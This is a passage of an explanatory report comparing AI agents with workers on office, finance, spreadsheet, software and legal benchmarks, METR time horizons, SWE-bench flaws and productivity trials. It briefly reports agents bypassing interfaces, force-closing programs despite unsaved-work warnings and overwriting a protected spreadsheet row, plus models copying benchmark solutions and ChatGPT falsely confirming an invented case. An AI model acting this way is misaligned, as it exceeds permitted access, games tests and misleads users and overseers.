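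Tasks that people find easy can still be hard for agents. Across five models, only 11% of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour were also easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. In a hotel-booking task, for example, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the screen. The agent locates the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks.

| Administrative work | How current systems do | Evidence |
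| --- | --- | --- |
| Short operations in one or two programs | Mostly right | Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the original test |
| Long forms, claims and records spread over several programs | Often unfinished or wrong | At best 44.3% full completion on OSWorld 2.0 |
| Keeping up with messages that change the job | Poor in the mid-2026 models tested | Partial scores of 45% to 46% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on those OSWorld 2.0 tasks |
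| Updating sales records under a company's controls | Usually fails | Gemini 4 Argon leads SnorkelRevOps with 18.4% |
| Scheduling | Unclear | OpenAI says Astra can organise a calendar, but its launch results have no separate score for it |

Some agents also take shortcuts. In about a third of 216 runs, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface the user would see, for example by reading an application's internal data directly. One agent repeatedly forced an office program to close and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents. These shortcuts can be quicker, but they can also bypass an office's controls, which are often built into the interface.

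TheAgentCompany, from Carnegie Mellon University in December 2024, simulates a whole start-up where agents have to browse the web, write code and use the chat program Slack, according to gentic.news. This is closer to office work than a test in a single program, because an agent may have to work out which colleague or document has the answer.

A customer service test has to check whether an agent follows the rules when a customer tries to talk it out of them. τ²-Bench (2025), by Barres, Dong and colleagues, gives the agent a company's written policy and access to its records, while another model plays the customer. The customer can also act, for instance by changing a setting on a phone. If the policy allows refunds for 24 hours and the customer asks after 30 hours, an agent that gives the refund fails, however charming it is. A good score would show that a system can apply a written policy.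 Experienced staff also know which customers the manager makes exceptions for, and that usually isn't in the policy.

### Research on company filings

A junior financial analyst reads the reports that companies file with regulators, compares companies, and builds spreadsheets that estimate what a business is worth. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* tests this work with 927 questions written at the level of a second- or third-year banking analyst. Vals AI bases its published scores on 450 of these questions, which it keeps private.

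Each question comes with several weighted checks. Some are "dealbreakers", facts or numbers without which the answer is useless. An answer that fails a dealbreaker gets no credit, and any other answer earns credit for the checks it passes. Vals AI also reports an "all-pass" score, the share of answers that pass every check. Three AI models grade the answers.

On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led version 2 of the test with a partial-credit score of 65.4%. Vals AI gives the best all-pass score as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another, so the best system answered roughly half the questions perfectly. Scores varied a lot by type of work.

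| Type of question | Best score | Leading model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analysing a company's earnings | 84.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Summarising and comparing filings | 83.4% | Muse Spark 1.3 Max |
| Calculating from reported figures | 81.8% | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| Explaining share price movements | 79.7% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Analysing disclosures | 74.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Adjusting reported figures | 60.5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
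| Comparing valuations of similar companies | 52.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Analysing the prices paid in past takeovers | 49.8% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Financial modelling | 34.5% | Muse Spark 1.2 |

Systems do well when the answer is in the documents but badly when they have to work it out. A common way to value a business that grows steadily is V = C ÷ (r − g), where C is next year's cash flow, r the discount rate (the return investors require) and g the growth rate. With a cash flow of $100 million, a discount rate of 8% and growth of 2%, the business is worth about $1.67 billion. If the analyst uses 9% by mistake, the value falls to $1.43 billion. That one error makes the valuation about $240 million too low even if every other input is right, so failing certain checks has to fail the whole answer.

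Vals AI has since moved to version 2.1. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on that version on 25 November, at 69.5%, according to Vals AI's *Vals Index*. Scores from different versions can't be read as a trend, because the test itself changes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.4% on Vals AI's *Finance Agent v1.1* and 51.5% on the harder version 2.

GPT-6 Astra came only 34th on version 2, with 53.5%, behind several much cheaper models.

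Vals AI doesn't sell a competing model, and it runs every model in the same harness, so its results are better evidence than a developer's own. However, it licenses 450 practice questions, which could give buyers an advantage on the test. Claims by firms that sell finance tools deserve more suspicion. In *Why General AI Falls Short in Finance*, Bustamante and Provost report that their company's product, Fintool, scored 90% on Vals AI's test, compared with 55.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

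Few of these tests include professionals' scores on the same questions. One exception is Deep FinResearch Bench, which grades complete research reports. Professional analysts scored 2.84 and AI systems 2.31 on a four-point scale, according to AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a buyer's guide from another vendor.

### Banking analysts' work

Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, tested agents on work done by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The researchers work for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help develop AI. Teams of professionals spent 5 to 10 days acting out a client project, playing the roles of partner, analyst and customer. Each project produced an average of 166 files, including emails, spreadsheets and slides. Professionals then wrote 480 tasks that an agent could complete using those files and ordinary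 office programs, without searching the web.

In one banking task, the agent has to search all the files for the share price implied by a valuation model and the earnings per share in a set of annual accounts, then divide the price by the earnings and reply with the ratio. Tasks have about four criteria on average, and the agent passes a task only if it meets all of them.

In January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the best overall score, 24.0%. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 tied for the best score on the banking tasks, 27.3%. Vidgen and colleagues ran each agent eight times on every task to measure its consistency. Gemini 3 Flash passed 13.4% of the tasks all eight times and 36.7% at least once, so it never passed about 63% of them.

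Gemini 3 Flash mostly kept failing the same tasks. If it had instead had a 24% chance on every task, it would have passed 89% of them at least once in eight attempts. Retrying helps only with the 23% of tasks that it passed on some attempts and failed on others, and only if somebody can tell which attempt is right.

The scores are low partly because the professionals could try out draft tasks on leading agents and make the tasks harder. But the banking tasks were easier than an analyst's work in one way, because only 27 of the 160 required a file, and agents did worse on those. The AI judge that marked the work was also Gemini 3 Flash. It agreed with people on 98.5% of a sample of checks, and Vidgen and colleagues found no sign that it favoured its own work, though the sample was small.

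The January models are several generations old. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that the public APEX-Agents leaderboard now uses the highest reasoning settings and newer software, so scores from separate runs aren't directly comparable.

Before writing the APEX-Agents tasks, Mercor surveyed 227 professionals about how they spend their time. Core activities, such as analysis and drafting, took up 47% of it. The rest went on administration, communication, meetings, learning and unproductive time. APEX-Agents mainly tests the core activities, so even a score of 100% would leave about half of the job largely untested.

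### Spreadsheets, databases and data science

Data analysts clean up data, build spreadsheets, write database queries and run statistical projects. They also have to decide which question to investigate and notice when the data are wrong.

Spreadsheets have the most tests. In one SpreadsheetBench example, the system has to calculate growth rates, forecast a company's inventories from the average of the previous two years, and then estimate the company's value. Scores on spreadsheet models vary widely.

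| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vals AI's Excel Modeling Benchmark v1.1 | An AI judge marks the work against a rubric | 77.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Model ML's test | Key outputs that are correct | 83.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| Model ML's test | Spreadsheets with every key output correct | 60.0%, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 |
| MBABench 2.0 | Tasks passed, out of 101 | 15.8%, GPT-6 Astra in Codex |

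Model ML sells AI tools to financial firms, and OpenAI published its results, so the figures come from interested parties. Their table is still useful because it shows that GPT-5.6 Sol got 83.3% of the key outputs right but got all of them right in only half of the spreadsheets. Someone who relies on a spreadsheet to set a price needs all of it to be right, or at least needs to know which cells are wrong.

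The harness matters too. On MBABench 2.0, Astra passed 15.8% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 7.9% in ChatGPT.

Database queries can return wrong results without producing an error message. Suppose a client has one invoice for $10,000 and two phone numbers. A query that joins the list of invoices to the list of phone numbers will list the invoice twice, so the total will be $20,000. The mistake is obvious only to someone who knows roughly what the client owes. OpenAI's launch results for Astra have no score for database queries. The closest is 63.9% on an internal test of database migration, which is mainly a programming job.

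OpenAI reports that Astra scored 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks, compared with 30.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34.7% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI doesn't describe the tasks or the pass mark alongside the scores. The results are reasonable evidence that Astra is better than Sol, but they don't show how Astra compares with a data scientist.

Most tests in all three fields give the system a question, so they can't measure whether it would choose a good one. Ethan Mollick's trial of Fable 5.2, in which it found its own research topic, is encouraging, but it is only one case. There is more evidence on how systems handle bad data. In 39 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, the agent has to deal with conflicting or outdated information, and XLANG Lab found that this was one of the agents' weakest areas. Only six tasks test whether an agent will ask the user when it should. On those, Opus 4.7 had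 a partial score of 52.0% and GPT-5.5 had 43.1%. OpenAI says Astra is better at asking when the answer could change the outcome.

### A month-end report

A month-end financial report combines all three fields. Suppose the bookkeeper at the paralegal's firm prepares one and the managing partner signs it. The table shows the closest evidence for each step and what the system would need besides ability.

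| Step | Nearest evidence | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the request: "October's figures by Thursday, please" | Agents tend to guess when they should ask | Unwritten knowledge: the partners want profit by type of case |
| Download the bank statement and the ledger | Short operations are mostly right | Access to the bank and the accounting software |
| Match payments to invoices and expense claims | Long record-keeping tasks are often wrong or unfinished | Access to the clients' files |
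| Ask staff for missing receipts | Agents overlook messages that arrive late | Permission to email staff |
| Correct the entries | 60.5% on adjustments to company accounts | Unwritten knowledge, and approval to change the ledger |
| Build the spreadsheet | 15.8% to 77.4%, depending on the test | Last month's version |
| Explain what changed since September | 84.8% on earnings analysis | Unwritten knowledge of why it changed |
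| Sign the report | None | The partner's approval |

The corrections are the hardest part to hand over. Suppose a firm's ledger shows a profit of $60,000 for October but needs three corrections. It counts all $18,000 of the rent paid for October to December as an October expense, although $12,000 belongs to later months. It omits $9,000 of work that an expert witness did in October but hasn't billed. It also counts a client's $15,000 deposit as income, although the money still belongs to the client. The correct profit is 60,000 + 12,000 − 9,000 − 15,000, or $48,000.

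An agent could work out the rent from the landlord's invoice. It could catch the deposit if it had access to the client's agreement with the firm. But no document in the accounts records the expert's work, and the bookkeeper knows about it only because the paralegal told her over lunch. Without that information, an agent would report $57,000 even if it did everything else right.

The firm would also want control over changes to its ledger. In the closest OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook while chat messages change the budget and the permitted suppliers. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one approval. The firm could reduce this risk by having the agent propose corrections for the bookkeeper to enter, though she would then have to understand each one.

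The partner takes responsibility for the figures when she signs, and she may have to explain them to the firm's bank or the tax authorities. An agent can speed up her checking by attaching the source document to every correction. It can't attach one for the expert's missing bill, so she or the bookkeeper would still have to ask the paralegal whether the firm still owed anyone for work done in October.

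## Tests in software and law

A programmer can check much of the code an AI system writes by running it. If a function is supposed to add up a column of figures, a short program can give it 2 and 3, check whether it returns 5, and repeat the test with almost no effort. Nobody has such a program for a legal argument. Another lawyer has to read it and judge whether a court would accept it, and two good lawyers may disagree.

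Automatic checking also makes AI systems easier to train. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. The method is harder to use where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

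### How METR times a task

The best-known measure of AI in software is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of the tasks a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the time humans need for each task. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another nine, the geometric mean is three hours (the square root of 1 × 9), while the ordinary average is five. If METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an expert's estimate.

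The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result a program can grade. METR thinks of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, since someone who already knew the project would be faster.

Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

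### Fitting the curve

Each model attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March note on its modelling assumptions. It is equivalent to

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t the time a skilled person needs, h the model's 50% time horizon, and β a number that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

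The 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 has horizons of about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, so its β is about 0.595. The fitted curve then gives these success rates.

| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 81% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

The curve is so shallow that, taken literally, it implies a 99% horizon of 19 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

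A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always passes with tasks that it always fails. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Readings above 16 hours

METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 on a larger set of 228 tasks. The later values in this table come from different calculations or tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

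| Model | 50% time horizon | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | January 2026 estimate |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | January 2026 estimate |
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | January 2026 estimate |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | January 2026 estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | January 2026 estimate |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | Same tasks, after a correction in March |
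| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Longer tasks, November 2026 |

The March correction removed a term in the calculation that had made every curve too shallow. It lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and none was longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31. If a model passes nearly every task, the results give little evidence of where it would begin to fail.

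The estimates were already fragile at 12 hours. About 15% of the tasks had public solutions, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores seemed legitimate.

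Failures on easy tasks can also distort the result. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and moved its 50% point to longer tasks.

On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure for Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information. Faisal also reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

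The doubling time is probably more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But an error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. METR also ignores failed human attempts, and including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time as well.

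### Work that a program can't mark

The November update also included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A system can apparently do the equivalent of a week's work on a well-specified program without being much good at deciding which program is worth writing.

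Results also vary a lot between fields. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR doesn't publish a horizon for legal work.

Even software work is harder outside a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks without help.

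| Human time the task needs | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of task mattered too. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart is badly misleading about what AI can do at work. The gap in levels is large. Fitting METR's formula to the two October figures, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with a working week for Astra on METR's tasks.

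The gap in growth is less clear. The same rough fit gives about 50 minutes for March, so OpenAI's horizon would have doubled roughly every five months, close to METR's trend. Naam's complaint is that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly, but two data points per month are too few to confirm or refute this. METR itself had warned that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it.

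### What happened to SWE-bench

A software test can also give wrong results if its answer key is wrong. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report or request, along with the code from before a human programmer resolved it, and writes its own solution without seeing the tests. It passes if its code solves the problem without breaking anything that worked before.

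In 2024 OpenAI had engineers pick out 500 sound problems, which became SWE-bench Verified. Developers quoted scores on it at nearly every launch until OpenAI gave it up in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved. Engineers found that 59.4% of them had seriously flawed tests or descriptions.

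In one problem, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. A programmer who solved the problem but gave the function a different name would fail. Other tests checked for features the description had left out.

About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left almost no room for a better model to score higher.

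The models had also been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it remembered the project's release notes.

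OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that test too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An AI-assisted review judged 200 tasks to be broken and human engineers judged 249 to be broken, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

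Sound tasks make up only about 70% of the test, so the best score, 80.3%, must include passes on broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. Models can also cheat. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

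No single test has replaced *SWE-bench Verified*, which Epoch AI's page for the benchmark now labels "Flawed". OpenAI used Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work by typing commands into a computer, as a headline result for GPT-6 Astra. For the November models it cited FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the software company Cognition. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on that test at about a fifth of the cost, International Business Times UK reports. OpenAI has asked experienced developers to write new tests from scratch, because bug reports and their fixes were never meant to be test questions.

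### The Bun port

Tests are more useful when a project's own programmers have built them up over years. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of websites, outside a web browser. In July 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer ported it from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The job covered 535,496 lines of code.

Nobody could have read that much code in the time. At 300 lines an hour, one pass would take the engineer 1,785 hours, or 223 eight-hour days. The project was possible because Bun already had a large set of tests. Most are JavaScript programs that check what Bun does, regardless of the language it is written in, so the agents could run them on the new version and keep working on whatever failed. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, also rejects code with many kinds of memory error.

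A port is unusually well suited to this method because the old program defines what the new one should do. An agent can settle any doubt about a feature by checking how the old version behaves. Most software projects have no such reference. A team building a new billing system, for example, has to find out what the accounts department wants before anyone can write a test for it.

Passing the tests also doesn't prove that the port is correct, since it could still have a security flaw or run slowly in a situation that no one thought to test. The engineer was in effect relying on the judgment of everyone who had written a test for Bun. A law firm has nothing comparable. It may have thousands of old briefs, but it can't run a new argument against them to see whether the argument fails.

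### AI products against practising lawyers

Since no program can mark most legal work, the closest substitute is to give AI and lawyers the same tasks and mark their answers in the same way. Vals AI did this in February 2025, comparing four legal AI products with lawyers working without AI. The products' makers chose which tasks to enter. The scores are rounded.

| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
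| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering questions about a document | 70% | 95% |
| Summarising documents | 50% | 77% |
| Analysing court transcripts | 54% | 78% |
| Extracting facts and clauses from documents | 71% | 75% |
| Building a chronology | 80% | 80% |
| Proposing and reviewing changes to a contract | 80% | 65% |
| Researching company filings | 70% | 55% |

The products did best when the answer was in a document they had been given. That helps with due diligence, in which lawyers search a company's contracts for clauses that could cause trouble before somebody buys the company. The lawyers did better than the products at changing contracts, which requires judging what the client can accept and what the other side will agree to.

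Later that year Vals AI compared lawyers with four products on legal research questions. The lawyers averaged 69% and the products 74% to 78%. ChatGPT, one of the four, was about as accurate as the specialised tools but worse at citing authoritative sources.

These results are from 2025, and current systems would probably score higher. But the results favor AI in one way, because the lawyers answered isolated questions without a client and so could not use their knowledge of a client's affairs.

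An average score can also be misleading in due diligence. Suppose a buyer's lawyers have to check 1,000 leases, 20 of which let the landlord cancel if the company changes hands. A system that finds 95% of those clauses will miss one. If that clause is in the lease on the main factory, the buyer could lose the use of the factory despite the system's high score.

### Long legal assignments

The newest legal tests require a finished piece of work. Each assignment in Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 has a detailed brief, and the system has to find the relevant facts in several documents and meet every requirement. Work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. The legal tasks in APEX-Agents are similarly strict.

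OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed assignments at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, at about a sixth of the cost, and that a version it configured for lawyers did better still. OpenAI published only the ratio, so the pass rates could be 5% and 11%, or 40% and 85%. The ratio does imply that Fable 5.2 failed more than half of the assignments, since Astra's pass rate can't exceed 100%.

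There is no human pass rate for comparison, so the results can rank AI systems but can't place them on a percentile scale.

Legal AI companies' opinions are weaker evidence. Harvey's head of applied research said that GPT-6 Astra approached legal work as "a discerning lawyer" would, but Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, and OpenAI chose the comment for its launch announcement, which Live Science quotes.

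### Invented citations

The best-known failure of AI in law is the invented citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions from around the world about filings that contain material invented by AI. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. That count understates the problem because it omits inventions that nobody noticed. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves rather than from lawyers. An error rate can't be calculated from the database because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI and got right.

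Small error rates add up over a long legal brief, as they do over a long job. If a system invents one citation in 100, a brief with 40 citations has a 33% chance of containing at least one invented citation. At one in 1,000, the chance is still about 4%.

Checking for invented citations is the part of legal work most like testing code, because a computer can look up every cited case in a legal database. A firm that files an invented case today has skipped an easy check.

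A real case that doesn't support the point is much harder to catch. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that searched real legal databases, and found that each still gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The paralegal could confirm in seconds that a cited case exists. To find out whether it helps her client, she or a lawyer has to read it, identify the facts that decided it, and judge whether the garden fence in that case was enough like the one in hers.

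### Where the two fields fall on the grid

Neither field has the percentiles that Google DeepMind's grid requires. The closest results suggest the following rough placements.

| Work | Closest evidence | Rough placement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-contained programming with automatic tests | Half of week-long tasks, on METR's measure | Probably Competent or higher |
| Programming inside a large company's own systems | 25% to 79% success at OpenAI, depending on the task | Unknown, for lack of a human success rate |
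| Finding and summarising facts in legal documents | Ahead of the lawyers' average in 2025 | Competent |
| Contract changes | Behind the lawyers' average in 2025 | Below Competent then, untested since |
| Long legal assignments | OpenAI's ratio between two models | Unknown |

The first placement rests on an inference, since METR measures how long tasks take skilled people but doesn't rank systems against them. Most programmers probably couldn't finish half of the week-long tasks across software, machine learning and cybersecurity, because few of them work in all three fields. The system's lead over specialists in each field would be smaller or might disappear.

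Programming therefore looks further ahead than law, but part of that lead is probably due to differences in testing. Researchers have built many coding tests that can be marked automatically, but few legal tests that compare AI with people.

### Answering for the work

A lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies, under Rule 11 of the court's procedural rules, that the legal arguments have a proper basis after a reasonable inquiry. If that certification is false, the judge can punish the lawyer and normally has to hold the firm jointly responsible. The judge in *Mata* wrote that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper. The lawyers were at fault because they didn't check its output and then stood by the invented cases after the court questioned them.

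The American Bar Association took the same position in a 2024 ethics opinion. Lawyers may use generative AI, but they must understand its limits, protect clients' confidential information and check the results as carefully as the task requires.

English judges have also refused to let lawyers pass the responsibility to someone else. In a 2025 case the High Court considered a filing with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on his client for the accuracy of legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

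Someone has to answer for software too, but less strictly. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, so a company that builds its website on Bun accepts most of the risk. Programmers can also release a corrected version within hours. A lawyer can withdraw a bad brief, but by then the client may have lost the case or the judge's trust.

The difference affects how much time AI can save. The engineer who supervised the Bun port could rely on the tests, and didn't have to promise a court that each of the 535,496 lines was sound. If the paralegal's firm used a system that drafted a perfect 40-citation brief in five minutes, the lawyer who signed it would still have to check every case. At five minutes each, that would take three hours and 20 minutes.

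The system could make citations quicker to check by attaching the relevant passage to each one. The paralegal could do most of the checking, but the lawyer would still sign the brief, and the judge would expect the lawyer to explain any false citation.

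## Experiments with workers and records from firms

Tests of a system working alone don't show how much time people save after checking its work. To find out, researchers let people use AI for some tasks but not others and compare the results, or they study firms' records from before and after staff started using it. Much of this research is on programmers, partly because their software records nearly every change they make.

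### METR's trial from late 2025

In August 2025 METR began a trial with 57 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The developers worked on their own projects for $50 an hour. They wrote down each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would probably have used AI on the tasks that suited it best, which would have made the comparison unfair.

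METR (2026) published results for more than 800 tasks the following February. The ten developers who had taken part in an earlier trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both results are compatible with no effect, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

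METR doesn't trust these figures, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. With AI, four of them would take one hour each and the other six would take 3.6 hours each. AI would cut her total from 40 hours to 25.6, a saving of 36%. If she keeps the four one-hour tasks out of the trial because she doesn't want to do them without AI, METR measures a saving of only 10%.

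Other problems made the results harder to interpret. One developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI. Some ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they struggled to say how long either had taken. METR also paid less than the $150 an hour it offered in its earlier trial, which may have discouraged people from taking part. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

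### The slowdown of early 2025

The earlier trial had only 16 developers and 246 tasks, but the developers were more willing to work without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI made them 19% slower, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%. On average, a task that would take two hours without AI would take about two hours and 23 minutes with it, but the developer would estimate that it had taken an hour and 36 minutes. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

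Becker and colleagues watched 143 hours of screen recordings and found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for their result. The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very strict standards, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Fewer than half had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, before. Becker and colleagues say that their result doesn't mean AI is useless in other settings, or that later models won't help in this one.

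The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now badly out of date. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at an hour, compared with about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how current systems affect programmers. The finding that people misjudge their own speed is probably less dated, because it concerns the people more than the models.

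People still report large gains. In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI and to produce 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For March 2025, when Becker and colleagues were measuring a slowdown, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times. Both results could be right, because the two groups were different and value isn't the same as speed. But METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey.

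### Trials in law, consulting and customer support

Programmers aren't typical office workers, and the evidence on other office workers is older. In the 2025 trial *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues gave 127 law students six legal tasks. Each student could use OpenAI's o1-preview for some tasks, a legal research tool called Vincent AI for others, and no AI for the rest. On five of the six tasks, productivity (which combines quality with speed) rose by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI.

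The students who used o1-preview analysed the law in more depth but also handed in some invented material. Those who used Vincent AI, which searches real legal sources, invented no more than students without AI. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so these results come from a model that is several generations old. The students also had no clients or practice to run, and a working lawyer who already knows the relevant cases might gain less.

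In a similar experiment in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 realistic tasks, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe, the consultants who used GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. On a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

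This illustrates jagged capability. Many of the consultants, though skilled, accepted a wrong answer because it was well written. The firm would have missed the problem if it had measured only their speed.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. The researchers compared agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average.

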